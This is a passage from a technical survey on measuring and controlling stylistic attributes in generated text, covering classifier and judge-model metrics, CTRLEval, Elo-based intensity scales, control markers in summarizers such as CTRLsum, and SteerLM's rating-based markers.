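For attributes with no obvious formula, researchers often train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes such as formal and informal. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, describe this as the usual way to check whether a rewrite has changed the style, but point out that it needs training data for every new style and doesn't measure degree. A partial remedy is to use the probability that the classifier assigns to a class instead of the class it picks. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that the classifier's picks correlate moderately to well with human judgments, and that the probabilities generally do better. But the probability doesn't measure how strong the attribute is, since a classifier can give a mildly formal text a 99 percent probability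 of being formal.

High test accuracy doesn't show that a classifier can measure control in generated text, because the test texts usually resemble the training texts. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, trained a topic classifier on news items, and it was right on 91.5 percent of the test items. When they applied it to machine-written texts, its scores had a Spearman correlation (Pearson correlation computed on ranks) of only 0.28 with people's ratings of how well the texts fit the requested topic.

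A worse problem arises when the same classifier both steers a system and scores it. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 10 percent of informal texts as formal. A system that can only write informally generates 20 candidates and outputs one that the classifier accepts, if there is one. If the errors are independent, at least one candidate passes with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent. The measured success rate would therefore be 88 percent for a system that never wrote a formal text. Scoring with a second classifier that has the same error rate but unrelated errors would give 10 percent, and one trained on the same data as the first would probably give a figure in between. The same inflation occurs, less visibly, when a classifier helps a system choose each token, as in FUDGE.

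Formulas have this problem too. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and gave higher rewards for lower error in reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The untrained model reached 0.210 when they generated 128 attempts per request and kept the one with the lowest error. The same two formulas supplied the reward, picked the best of the 128 attempts and produced all three error figures. The training clearly changed how the model rewrites, since the model stopped copying its sources. Chang and colleagues also confirmed that a judge model can detect changes in the attributes they measured. But the drop to 0.119 shows improvement only in formula scores, and only readers or an independent metric could show how much harder or more formal the texts became.

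### Filling in blanks: CTRLEval

Ke and colleagues designed CTRLEval to avoid training on any particular attribute. It uses PEGASUS, a language model whose original training task was to fill in missing parts of a text. To check whether a review is positive, CTRLEval adds a phrase such as "It was" and a blank, then compares the probabilities that PEGASUS gives to "good" and "bad" in the blank. Because the result depends on the phrasing, it combines 72 variants for sentiment and 32 for topic. Let $P_j(a)$ be the probability, under variant $j$, of the word that stands for label $a$. Variants that make the label words more probable overall get more weight, and the weighted average then simplifies to

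$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_j P_j(a)}{\sum_j \sum_{a'} P_j(a')}$$

where $a'$ runs over all the labels. Say one variant gives "good" a probability of 0.03 and "bad" 0.01, while another gives them 0.002 and 0.008. The score for "positive" is 0.032/0.050, or 0.64. The second variant favours "bad", but it has little influence because neither word fits its blank well.

CTRLEval's label scores add up to 1, so they cannot show that no label applies. The study used four topics (computers, politics, religion and science), so even a cake recipe would score at least 0.25 on one of them. Two further scores measure text quality. The first measures how predictable each sentence is from the rest of the text, and the second measures how well the text and its given opening predict each other.

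To test CTRLEval, Ke and colleagues collected 360 texts with a requested sentiment and 960 with a requested topic from four earlier control systems. Five crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5. CTRLEval's attribute score had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the average rating for topic but only 0.29 for sentiment. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the ratings that a straight-line fit to the score explains, which is 27 percent for topic and 8 percent for sentiment. The baselines did worse, and several had almost no relation to the attribute ratings. CTRLEval's score is accurate enough to compare systems over many texts, but not to decide whether a single text is positive.

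Disagreement among the raters can't explain much of this gap. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.63 for the sentiment task and 0.62 for the topic task. Averaging five ratings cancels much of the individual noise. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.89 for the average, so a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.94 with that average.

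### Human ratings as the standard

Nearly every validity figure for a metric comes from comparing it with human ratings, which are flawed too, partly because some raters don't pay attention. Ke and colleagues put a deliberately damaged text in each batch and discarded submissions that rated it above the others, so their agreement figures include only raters who passed this check.

Even attentive raters may not judge the attributes separately. Pauli and colleagues compared the average ratings for style, content and fluency in several collections of rewritten sentences. Style and fluency ratings correlated at 0.69 in a formality collection and 0.83 in a collection of simplified sentences. In the second collection, a metric that measured fluency perfectly and ignored style would therefore still correlate at 0.83 with the style ratings. Pauli and colleagues suggest that good rewrites tend to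 be good in every respect. In a sentiment collection, style and content correlated at −0.34, perhaps because larger changes in sentiment also damage the content. A high correlation with human ratings is thus weak evidence that a metric measures the right attribute, unless the test texts vary that attribute separately from the others.

Agreement also differs by language. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, had three people rate how well each of about 20,000 machine-written texts in ten languages matched the style of a sample. Agreement on style (alpha) was 0.95 in Bengali and French but 0.58 in Filipino. A metric may therefore correlate poorly with the Filipino ratings because the ratings are inconsistent, and the raw correlation doesn't show whether this is the reason.

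### How well judge models score style

A judge model is a language model that is asked a question about a text or a pair of texts, such as which of the two is more formal. It can assess any attribute a user can describe, needs no training data and costs far less than human raters, but it has biases that a counting rule cannot have. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) reports that small changes in the prompt can change the scores and that judges tend to favour longer texts. Many judges are commercial models that their providers update often, which makes results hard to reproduce.

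The order of the texts can also affect a judge's ranking. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) first asked a judge to rank five texts by humour, shown together in random order. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model put the first text in last place 67 percent of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 39 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The researchers then switched to pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first text produces a tie.

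Swapping the order doesn't stop a judge from confusing attributes such as fluency and relevance, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) says happens often. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested this by varying how research ideas were presented. Clarity scores changed the most, followed by feasibility scores. Clarity can reasonably depend on presentation, but describing an idea better doesn't make it more feasible. A judge's relevance score may likewise depend partly on how well the text reads.

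Recent figures for agreement with people are moderate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, had GPT-5-mini rate the intensity of requested attributes from 1 to 7, and three of the researchers rated 126 of the same outputs. Agreement between the judge and the people had a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Labroo and colleagues report a score of 14 out of 18 for their judge, GPT-4.1, but the three people involved saw its rankings and said whether they agreed, which is easier than ranking the texts themselves. (Judges of translations raise separate questions, which belong with fidelity.)

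In the largest recent test, Jangra and de Wynter compared 32 metrics with their human ratings. Judge models correlated clearly better with the ratings than word-overlap and embedding metrics did. But correlation is sensitive to ties and lopsided ratings, and it doesn't account for how well people agree with one another. Jangra and de Wynter therefore fitted a regression that converts each metric's output into a predicted human rating, and tested the predictions on new texts. They scored the predictions on a scale from the performance of always guessing the average rating to the level of agreement among the human raters. On this scale, simple word-overlap and embedding metrics did at least as well on style as the strongest judges. Combining metrics roughly doubled the best single score for style, but the individual metrics were weak.

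Judges are still useful, because calibration requires human ratings from the same kind of task, which a developer with a new attribute won't have. Judges also lost less performance on a harder test in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), which measured how well metrics could pick the text that matched a given style. When language models had written both candidates in response to the same query, performance dropped from its level in the easiest setting by 38.3 percent for style embeddings, 26.7 percent for word-overlap metrics and 11.3 percent for judges. Refining the judges' prompts gave inconsistent gains.

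### Ten levels of anger

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether a text has an attribute, but Zhou and colleagues set out to measure how much of it a text has and whether a user can adjust the amount in small steps. They defined ten levels, from 0 to 9, for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. GPT-4-turbo wrote 1,500 queries, such as a question about why someone used another person's things without permission. The paper lists 300 queries per attribute in one place and 500 in another, but only 300 fits the total.

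People and judge models find it hard to say that a text has an anger level of 6, and much easier to say which of two texts is angrier. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Elo assigns each text a rating $R$ such that the probability of the judge picking text A over text B depends only on the difference:

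$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If one text is rated 100 points above another, the judge has a 64 percent chance of picking it as the stronger example of the attribute. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" falls near 860, "I'm quite upset about this" near 1,570 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" near 2,130. The ratings have no natural zero. The judge distinguishes texts 100 points apart equally well anywhere on the scale, but readers may not feel every 100-point gap as the same increase in anger.

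To avoid comparing every pair of texts, Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 texts thoroughly, then rated each new text by comparing it with library texts of similar rating. In a simulation, this took as little as a third of the comparisons that other strategies needed. For conciseness, they counted words instead. Their prompt asked for three sentences at every level of conciseness, so if a model complied, its word count mostly reflected the length of its sentences.

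To validate the ratings, they sampled pairs of texts at different rating gaps and asked people which text had more of the attribute. The share of people who chose the higher-rated text followed the Elo curve closely over a wide range of gaps. Ratings based on GPT-3.5's choices fitted less well. Comparing the ratings with people's choices in this way gives better evidence than a single correlation, because it tests the formula's predictions for gaps of different sizes. However, the paper reports neither the number of pairs nor the number of annotators, and doesn't mention showing GPT-4 each pair in both orders.

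Three measures summarize how well a model follows the levels. Mean-MAE is the distance between the average rating at each level, $r_c$, and a target, $r_c^*$. The targets are evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum that the researchers chose for each attribute:

$$\text{Mean-MAE} = \sum_{c=0}^{9} |r_c - r_c^*|, \qquad r_c^* = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{9}\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

The printed formula sums the error over the levels, but the text describes an average, which would be one-tenth as large. The second measure, Mean-STD, is the standard deviation of ratings across queries at each level, averaged over the levels. Relevance is the share of responses that GPT-4-turbo classifies as relevant to the query.

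The paper compares two ways to set the level of an attribute. In prompting, the level is described in words, such as "slightly irritated". Representation engineering finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the attribute and shifts the activations along it by a chosen amount. For each model and attribute, the researchers tried 20 wordings or strengths on separate questions and kept the sequence that worked best. The table gives Mean-MAE after this selection, with Llama 2 in three sizes.

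| Attribute | Prompting, 7B | Prompting, 13B | Prompting, 70B | Prompting, GPT-4 | Repr. eng., 7B | Repr. eng., 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Happiness | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Formality | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Understandability | 1.55 | 1.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Conciseness | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.40 | 1.39 |

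The paper doesn't state the unit for these numbers, but they look like average errors in levels on the ten-level scale, since they are far too small to be Elo points. If so, a model that always wrote at the middle of the scale would have an average error of 2.5 levels, and GPT-4 is off by 0.5 to 0.8 levels.

The paper's account of model size doesn't fit its own results. Zhou and colleagues write that size may hurt performance, but they cite a steady fall in Mean-MAE as Llama grows, which would be an improvement. Under prompting, the error doesn't fall steadily for any attribute. From 7B to 70B, it rises for anger, happiness and formality and falls for understandability and conciseness, and the average is 0.96 at both sizes. Contrary to the text, GPT-4 isn't best on every attribute. It has the lowest average error, but smaller Llama models do better on happiness and the largest does better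 on conciseness. GPT-4 also has the best relevance scores, between 0.99 and 1.00, though Zhou and colleagues concede that this may be because a GPT-4 model was the judge.

The results favor prompting over representation engineering more clearly. Prompting has the lower Mean-MAE in 12 of 15 comparisons, including those with Mistral 7B. The biggest exception is understandability with Mistral, where representation engineering cuts the error from 3.70 to 2.08 and raises relevance from 0.72 to 0.97. With the 13B Llama, it cuts the error for the same attribute from 1.63 to 0.58, but relevance drops from 0.91 to 0.72, so more than a quarter of the answers don't address the question. Representation engineering also produces much steadier lengths, with a Mean-STD for conciseness of 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 2.68 to 3.62 for prompting.

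Ordinary users won't get results this good, because they don't test 20 wordings first. When Zhou and colleagues used the same ten phrases for every attribute, from "extremely not" to "extremely", GPT-4's Mean-MAE rose from 0.51 to 1.00 for anger and from 0.73 to 1.75 for formality. The best wordings also differed by model and were sometimes odd. For example, the one that worked best for getting GPT-4 to level 3 of formality was "highly inappropriate".

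The averages also don't show how much single outputs vary. With selected wordings, GPT-4's Mean-STD was between 1.03 and 1.33 for the four attributes other than conciseness. If outputs at each level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one level, a request one level higher produces the more intense text only about 76 percent of the time, so a user could not reliably tell ten levels apart.

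### Reading a response curve

A response curve plots the measured value against the requested value and shows what kind of error a model makes, which can't be seen from a single average. The table shows four invented models asked for intensities from 2 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The noisy model writes two texts per request. "Average error" is the mean distance between the average output at each level and the request, as in Mean-MAE, and "spread" is the standard deviation within a level, as in Mean-STD.

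| Response | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Slope | Pearson | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | undefined | 1.2 | 0 |
| Shifted | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Compressed | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Noisy | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |

The flat and shifted models have similar average errors, but the flat model's output doesn't change with the request, while the shifted model's output rises level for level with the request and is always one level too high. A user can correct the shift by asking for one level less. The compressed model can be corrected only in part, because its output is $2 + 0.5x$ for a request of $x$. A user who wants 5 can ask for 6, but getting 6 would require a request for 8, which is off the scale. The noisy model has an average error of zero even though every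 one of its texts is off by a full level. Changing the request can't fix that, but generating several texts and measuring each one can.

When people request intensities as numbers, the output usually seems to vary less than requested. *From Words to Widgets* tested Qwen3-8B with instructions such as "formality: 2/7" on 100 writing prompts. On average, each extra step in the request raised the judge's rating by 0.32 (a slope of 0.32), so going from 1 to 7 raised it by about 1.9 points instead of 6. A method that amplifies the effect of the attribute's wording on each token's probability had an average slope of 0.61. The slopes differed from the ideal value of 1 by an average of 0.69 for the numeric instructions and 0.40 for the amplification. These differences are almost exactly 1 minus the average slopes, which means that hardly any attribute overshot.

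Part of that compression may come from the judge, GPT-5-mini. If it rarely gives ratings of 1 or 7, every slope comes out too low. This would affect both methods, so the advantage of amplification is more certain than the figure of 0.32. The effect of amplification also levelled off at about 3.3 times the normal strength, and a straight line fitted across that point would average the steep part of the curve with the flat part.

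Rank correlations can't detect shift or compression, because they depend only on the order of the outputs. Labroo and colleagues asked three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for five levels of a single attribute, had the judge rank the five outputs and correlated the ranks with the requested levels. For formality in short arguments, the average Spearman correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99. These models nearly always put the levels in the right order, but the five texts could still differ far too little in formality. All of these graded tests used small or older models, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

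For clarity, by contrast, Llama 3.2 11B had an average correlation of −0.02 on the same task, with a standard deviation of 0.52 across prompts. Five texts in random order would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the requested level had no detectable effect on the ranking. Either the model wrote equally clear arguments at every level, or the judge could not distinguish degrees of clarity. Only three of the 18 judgments in the human check were about clarity, too few to determine which explanation is right.

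## Markers learned in training, and why models ignore them

A program can easily identify properties of training texts, such as their length or the people they mention, and turn them into markers. Users can then give the trained model the same markers to control its output, which often works. In one well-documented case, however, a strong summarizer trained on length markers wrote summaries whose length was unrelated to the marker.

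### Ten length markers, step by step

Fan and colleagues trained their summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail news articles as follows:

1. Measure the length of each human summary in the training set, which has about 287,000 articles.
2. Sort the summaries by length into ten bins of roughly equal size, so about 28,700 per bin.
3. Add ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each bin.
4. Put the token for the summary's bin in front of the article.
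5. Train the model as usual to predict the summary from the input, which now starts with the token.
6. At test time, put the token for the desired length in front of a new article.

The training objective stays the same. The new tokens start with no meaning, and the model learns what each one stands for only from the summaries paired with it. Each bin holds the same number of summaries, so the model gets as many examples of very long summaries as of average ones. However, bins are less precise where summaries are sparse, because each one has to cover a wide range of lengths. A user who picks the last token is asking for a summary like the longest tenth in the training set, rather than for a specific number of words.

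Markers for entities took more care. Fan and colleagues replaced each name in an article and its summary with a numbered token such as "@entity3", then put one of these tokens in front of the article. For training, they picked an entity that the human summary mentioned but a baseline model without markers had left out. If the baseline would have mentioned the entity anyway, the model could satisfy the request without using the marker and would learn little from that example.

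These requests succeeded more often for entities from the article's first three sentences than for those from anywhere in the article. Fan and colleagues report that the model performs poorly on entities that human summaries rarely mention, such as minor figures far from the beginning. That fits the training data, in which every marker names an entity that a person found important enough to include in a summary.

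### Keywords as markers

CTRLsum, the summarizer that He and colleagues built on BART, uses a much richer marker. Its training keywords are most of the content words in the human-written summary, so every keyword in the input also appears in the summary the model has to produce. He and colleagues did this so that the model would not ignore users' keywords.

A model trained on nearly complete keyword lists rarely writes content words that aren't on the list. He et al. fix this problem with keyword dropout, which deletes some keywords at random during training. For example, the list for an article about an attack on an oil refinery might lose "refinery" while the target summary still contains it. The model thus learns to use the listed words without treating the list as complete.

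He and colleagues repeated Fan and colleagues' entity test on 100 articles. They also trained CTRLsum with two other networks. One was the older convolutional design that Fan and colleagues had used. The other was a transformer, the design behind BART and most current language models, but without BART's earlier training on general text. The table shows how often the requested entity appeared in the summary.

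| Model | Entity from first three sentences | Entity from whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, no request | 15.3% | 7.6% |
| Fan and colleagues, entity marker | 61.2% | 33.8% |
| BART, no request | 61.4% | 29.0% |
| CTRLsum, convolutional | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| CTRLsum, transformer without earlier training | 92.6% | 88.3% |
| CTRLsum, BART | 97.6% | 94.8% |

With a marker, Fan and colleagues' model mentions entities from the first three sentences 61 percent of the time, a large increase over its baseline. BART mentions them equally often without any request, so the same rate is not evidence of control in that model. The two baselines may differ partly because of how mentions are counted. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, "Linda MacDonald" and "MacDonald" have different tokens, so a summary with the full name would not satisfy a request for the surname.

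The choice of network made a big difference. The convolutional version of CTRLsum did worse than Fan and colleagues' model, even though it used the same settings and was trained on far more keywords per article. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues trained only on entities the baseline had missed. But they also used anonymized names where CTRLsum used ordinary words, so the comparison doesn't show whether this is why their model did better.

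A summary counts as a success in this test as long as it contains the requested name. Given the keyword "Virginia" and an article about the US no-fly list, CTRLsum wrote a sentence about lawsuits in Oregon and Virginia, which counts as a success although it says almost nothing about Virginia. He and colleagues therefore also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how accurately and how relevantly summaries covered the requested entity. Crowd workers tended to ignore the request and rate the texts as general summaries, so the researchers turned to two people they knew, a physicist and a law graduate. Control was most useful for entities that an ordinary summary would leave out. For entities that appeared neither in the human summary nor in the first three sentences of the article, CTRLsum scored 4.0 for both accuracy and relevance, while BART, which was given no request, scored 1.3 and 1.2. The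 systems were much closer for entities in the human summary, where CTRLsum scored 3.5 for accuracy and 4.2 for relevance, and BART scored 3.8 and 3.7.

CTRLsum's ability to follow keywords did not extend to requests written as a sentence. When He and colleagues made it begin its output with "a summary focused on [entity] is:", the entity appeared in the rest of the summary only 17.6 percent of the time, less often than in summaries BART wrote without any request. CTRLsum had learned to use a list of words placed before the article, and nothing in its training connected this sentence with what the summary should cover.

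### A length code with no effect

He and colleagues also trained BART on length markers, using Fan and colleagues' method. They sorted the training summaries by length into five equal-sized buckets and put each summary's bucket code in front of its article. To test responsiveness, they generated a summary of each of 1,000 documents under all five codes and computed the Pearson correlation between the requested bucket and the output's actual bucket.

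For comparison, they controlled length through CTRLsum's keywords. They calculated the average number of keywords for each length bucket in the training data. At test time they gave the model that many keywords, choosing the ones a second model rated most likely to belong in the summary. The table also shows the average distance, in buckets, between the output and the human summary when the systems with length control were given the human summary's bucket.

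| System | News, correlation | News, distance | Papers, correlation | Papers, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no request | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| BART with length code | −0.02 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 1.06 |
| CTRLsum, no length request | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CTRLsum, number of keywords | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The two systems without a length request score zero because they write the same summary all five times. BART with the length code scores no better even though its input changes each time, so it clearly ignores the code. ROUGE scores would not have revealed this on the scientific papers, where the model with the code scored 45.9 on ROUGE-1 and plain BART scored 45.2.

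Keyword control instead changes length through content, since CTRLsum has more to fit in when it receives more keywords. In one example, it received the keywords for the shortest bucket, "Iraqi troops ISIS oil refinery come days attacking Baiji refinery base Tikrit", and wrote a 26-word summary containing all of them. The model doesn't need to represent length to do this, and the user can get a longer summary only by adding content that the second model has picked. The control is also far from exact, with a correlation of 0.53, although this figure probably understates how much the summary of a single article changes, because the calculation pools documents whose summaries differ in length for other reasons.

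### What a marker adds once the source is known

He et al. were not very surprised that the model ignored the length code. In their view, a strong summarizer already learns to predict the right length from the article, which makes the code less useful.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, provide a way to make this argument precise. They prove how much a model loses by ignoring a marker. Training reduces the model's loss, which measures how improbable the correct outputs are under the model. Let $H(y \mid x)$ be the entropy of the output given the source, meaning the uncertainty that remains about $y$ for someone who knows $x$. This is the lowest average loss that a model can reach if it ignores the marker $c$. If it uses the marker, the lowest loss is $H(y \mid x, c)$. The difference is the mutual information between output and marker once the source is known:

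$$I(y; c \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, c) = H(c \mid x) - H(c \mid x, y)$$

The second form is a standard identity, and it simplifies for length markers. A rule computes the marker from the output, so the output determines the marker and $H(c \mid x, y)$ is zero. The added loss from ignoring a length marker is therefore exactly $H(c \mid x)$, which measures how hard the marker is to guess from the article.

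With five equally common buckets, ignoring the marker adds $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, to the loss per summary if the article gives no clue to the bucket. If the bucket suggested by the article is right 90 percent of the time, and the other four are equally likely otherwise, the increase is 0.67 bits. If the article always reveals the bucket, the increase is zero, so training does not teach the model to use the marker.

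This also explains why control by keywords works better. A list of 20 keywords carries about 111 bits, as estimated in an earlier section. Some of the keywords are easy to guess from the article, but a model that ignored the list would still lose far more than 2.32 bits of information.

It is less clear whether BART's length code was easy to guess. Suppose the human summaries in the test set are spread evenly over the five buckets, as they are in training. A system that always wrote a summary from the middle bucket would then have an average distance of 1.20, the same as BART's for news without a request. If BART had learned to predict length well, its distance should be smaller. But BART could still predict which articles have longer summaries while writing too much or too little overall, and the average distance would not show this. The correlation between its unrequested lengths and those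 of the human summaries would settle the question, but He and colleagues report only the distance.

Fan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the same news articles. They write that even people have difficulty predicting the right length of a summary, as does their baseline. If the article lacks the information needed to predict the length, a stronger model can't predict it either, and the marker should provide close to its full 2.32 bits.

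Another explanation, which neither paper tests, is that the training signal was too weak. The summaries average 55 tokens, so 2.32 bits come to about 0.04 bits per token, and most of that probably concerns one kind of decision, whether to stop at the end of a sentence. Fan and colleagues trained their network from scratch with the markers in place. BART could already write before the code was introduced, and He and colleagues fine-tuned it for 20,000 small steps, between four and five passes through the news data. It may have learned to summarize well long before it learned what the code meant. The proof by Castillo and colleagues concerns the best possible model and does not cover how quickly training reaches it.

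Conversely, a model may use a marker that adds almost no information. Fan and colleagues used a style marker for the news outlet, which was probably easy to guess from the article because each article came from the same outlet as its summary. Changing the marker still changed the output, and summaries in the Daily Mail style were slightly longer and more repetitive, as they are in the training data. When the marker and the article contain the same information, the model can reach the same loss with either, and the theory doesn't determine which it will use.

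### Training sources with more than one output

If a model ignores a marker because it can infer the marked attribute from the source, the simplest remedy is to train it on several outputs for each source, each with a different marker. When the same article appears with both a short summary and a long one, the model can't tell from the article which length to produce.

MACSum has this structure, with randomly assigned lengths and several summaries per source. BART with text markers responded to length requests nearly as strongly as the human writers did for news, but not for meetings. The news result supports He and colleagues' explanation. But MACSum's markers were also ordinary words, such as "Length: Long", that BART had learned in earlier training, which may partly explain the result. On the same news data, a version that received the request as trained vectors hardly responded to it.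 The marker was equally informative in both versions, so making a marker hard to guess is not enough to ensure control.

A model doesn't always need several outputs per source to learn a marker. Chai and colleagues trained BART on one headline per article, and its headlines still matched the length marker well above chance. Their classifier guessed the length class from the article with 73 percent accuracy, so the marker can add up to 0.84 bits of information once the article is known, compared with about 0.94 bits without the article. A marker therefore doesn't have to be independent of the source for a model to learn it, as long as the source leaves enough uncertainty about the marker.

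A more direct test is to change how predictable the text is and see whether control changes with it. Castillo and colleagues did this with Mancelle, a model that receives markers from the start of its training on general text. The markers come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The larger version of Mancelle, with 3 billion parameters, uses 844 groups of these features as markers. Each stretch of roughly 256 tokens comes with a list of concepts it contains and others it doesn't.

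Before training, the researchers cut the documents at 15 percent of the boundaries between stretches and shuffled what followed, so an article about volcanoes might continue with a passage on tax law. The preceding text then doesn't help predict the next passage, but the markers still describe it. In a version of the model with about 400 million parameters, this splicing raised the score for requested concepts by 12.2 percent at the strongest setting, with no change in fluency. Similar models without a marker input seemed to get harder to steer when trained on spliced text, so the gain probably comes from greater reliance on the markers rather than from any general benefit of shuffled documents. However, the experiment compares individual training runs, so chance differences between them could explain part of a gain this size.

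For the later training on conversations, Castillo and colleagues deliberately created several outputs per source. They assigned three unrelated concepts to each of 137,001 instructions and had GPT-4.1-mini write one reply per concept, working the concept in without naming it. For example, a reply about clothes drawers might use the vocabulary of equipment rental. They dropped the 12 percent of replies in which the concept had changed a factual answer, which left about 361,000.

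They chose GPT-4.1-mini over a newer and stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its replies varied more between concepts. Two of its replies to the same instruction under different concepts shared 18.5 percent of their 32 strongest features, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Without any assigned concept, replies to the same instruction shared 52 percent. When replies have less in common, a model can predict less from the instruction alone and gains more from using the marker. However, replies with a concept had a median length of 1,167 characters, against 338 for ordinary replies, so a model trained on them may also learn to write longer replies whenever it receives a concept.

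This data had its clearest effect on another model, Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size. Before the training, Pythia responded only weakly to concepts described in its prompt. After training on the same replies, with the concept stated in the prompt, it expressed requested concepts even more strongly than Mancelle did. This is consistent with the explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because the training was also Pythia's first practice with requests of this kind, and Castillo and colleagues did not train a comparison model on one reply per instruction.

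### SteerLM: markers from human ratings

Length and names are easy to compute, but no simple rule can tell how helpful or funny an answer is. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, get such markers from human ratings. They start with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers rated each response for properties such as quality, toxicity and humor. The training then has four steps:

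1. Convert the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and train a model to predict them from a prompt and response.
2. Use this rating model to score further conversations that have no such ratings.
3. Train a second model to write each response given the prompt and a line of scores, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
4. Have the second model answer training prompts with quality set to 9, score the answers with the rating model, and train on them again.

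The last step labels each answer with the rating model's scores instead of the requested ones. If the prompt requested quality 9 and the answer was rated 6, the answer goes back into training as an example of 6, so the marker continues to match the rated quality.

The scores affect the output. A model trained on all the Open Assistant conversations without scores earned 79.7 percent as many points from a GPT-4 judge as ChatGPT-3.5 did. A model trained with scores, and asked for quality and helpfulness of 9 at test time, earned 96.2 percent. Both models learned from the same good and bad answers, but only the second could be asked for good ones. This comparison covers only the top of the scale, so it doesn't show whether a request for quality 5 yields an answer of quality 5.

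Dong and colleagues tested intermediate values for toxicity. They requested levels 0, 3, 6 and 9 in response to 100 provocative prompts and scored the answers with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. They rise with the requested level (Pearson correlation 0.97) but span only 4 percent of the classifier's scale. More than half of the increase comes between levels 0 and 3, and going from 6 to 9 adds only 0.008. The control error is unknown because Perspective's scale differs from the one the volunteers used.

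Humor behaved more like a switch in the paper's two example prompts. At humor levels up to 6, the model replied to a request for a joke that it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at low levels, added a quip to the list at 6, and at 9 answered "By spending it with you, of course!" Dong and colleagues suggest that refusing to joke could suit a formal chatbot. It is also a side effect, because a user who asks for less humor doesn't get the joke they requested.

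Two people may give the same response different ratings, so $H(c \mid x, y)$ is no longer zero, as it is for computed markers, and this noise makes the marker less useful. *HelpSteer* (2023) trained SteerLM on new ratings from 0 to 4, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a further set with at least three raters per response. The attributes were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Even after the researchers discarded about half of the ratings, agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. Predicted ratings may help, because a model averages over the habits of many raters. Dong and colleagues gained 4.6 points on the ChatGPT comparison by replacing human scores with predicted ones.

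Some of these markers also add little information. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so one score largely predicts the other. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, so its marker is almost constant. By the same reasoning as for length, training should do little to teach a model to use the correctness or coherence marker, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

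The same score can also mean different things in different datasets. From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, the average response tripled in length, from 497 to 1,493 characters, while the average verbosity score rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. Earlier work had requested a verbosity of 4, but on the new scale Wang and colleagues got better answers by requesting 2.

### Do the successors produce the requested scores?

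Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original SteerLM has no mechanism to make its responses match the requested scores. Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, aims for the distribution given by Bayes' rule, where the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, given requested scores $c$, is proportional to $p(c \mid x, y)\,p(y \mid x)$. The first factor comes from the rating model and the second from a model trained without scores.

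To approximate it, they sample ten responses to each prompt from the original SteerLM model, $q'$, and calculate two weights for each response $y_i$:

$$w_i \propto \frac{p(c \mid x, y_i)\,p(y_i \mid x)}{q'(y_i \mid x, c)}, \qquad b_i \propto \frac{q_\theta(y_i \mid x, c)}{q'(y_i \mid x, c)}$$

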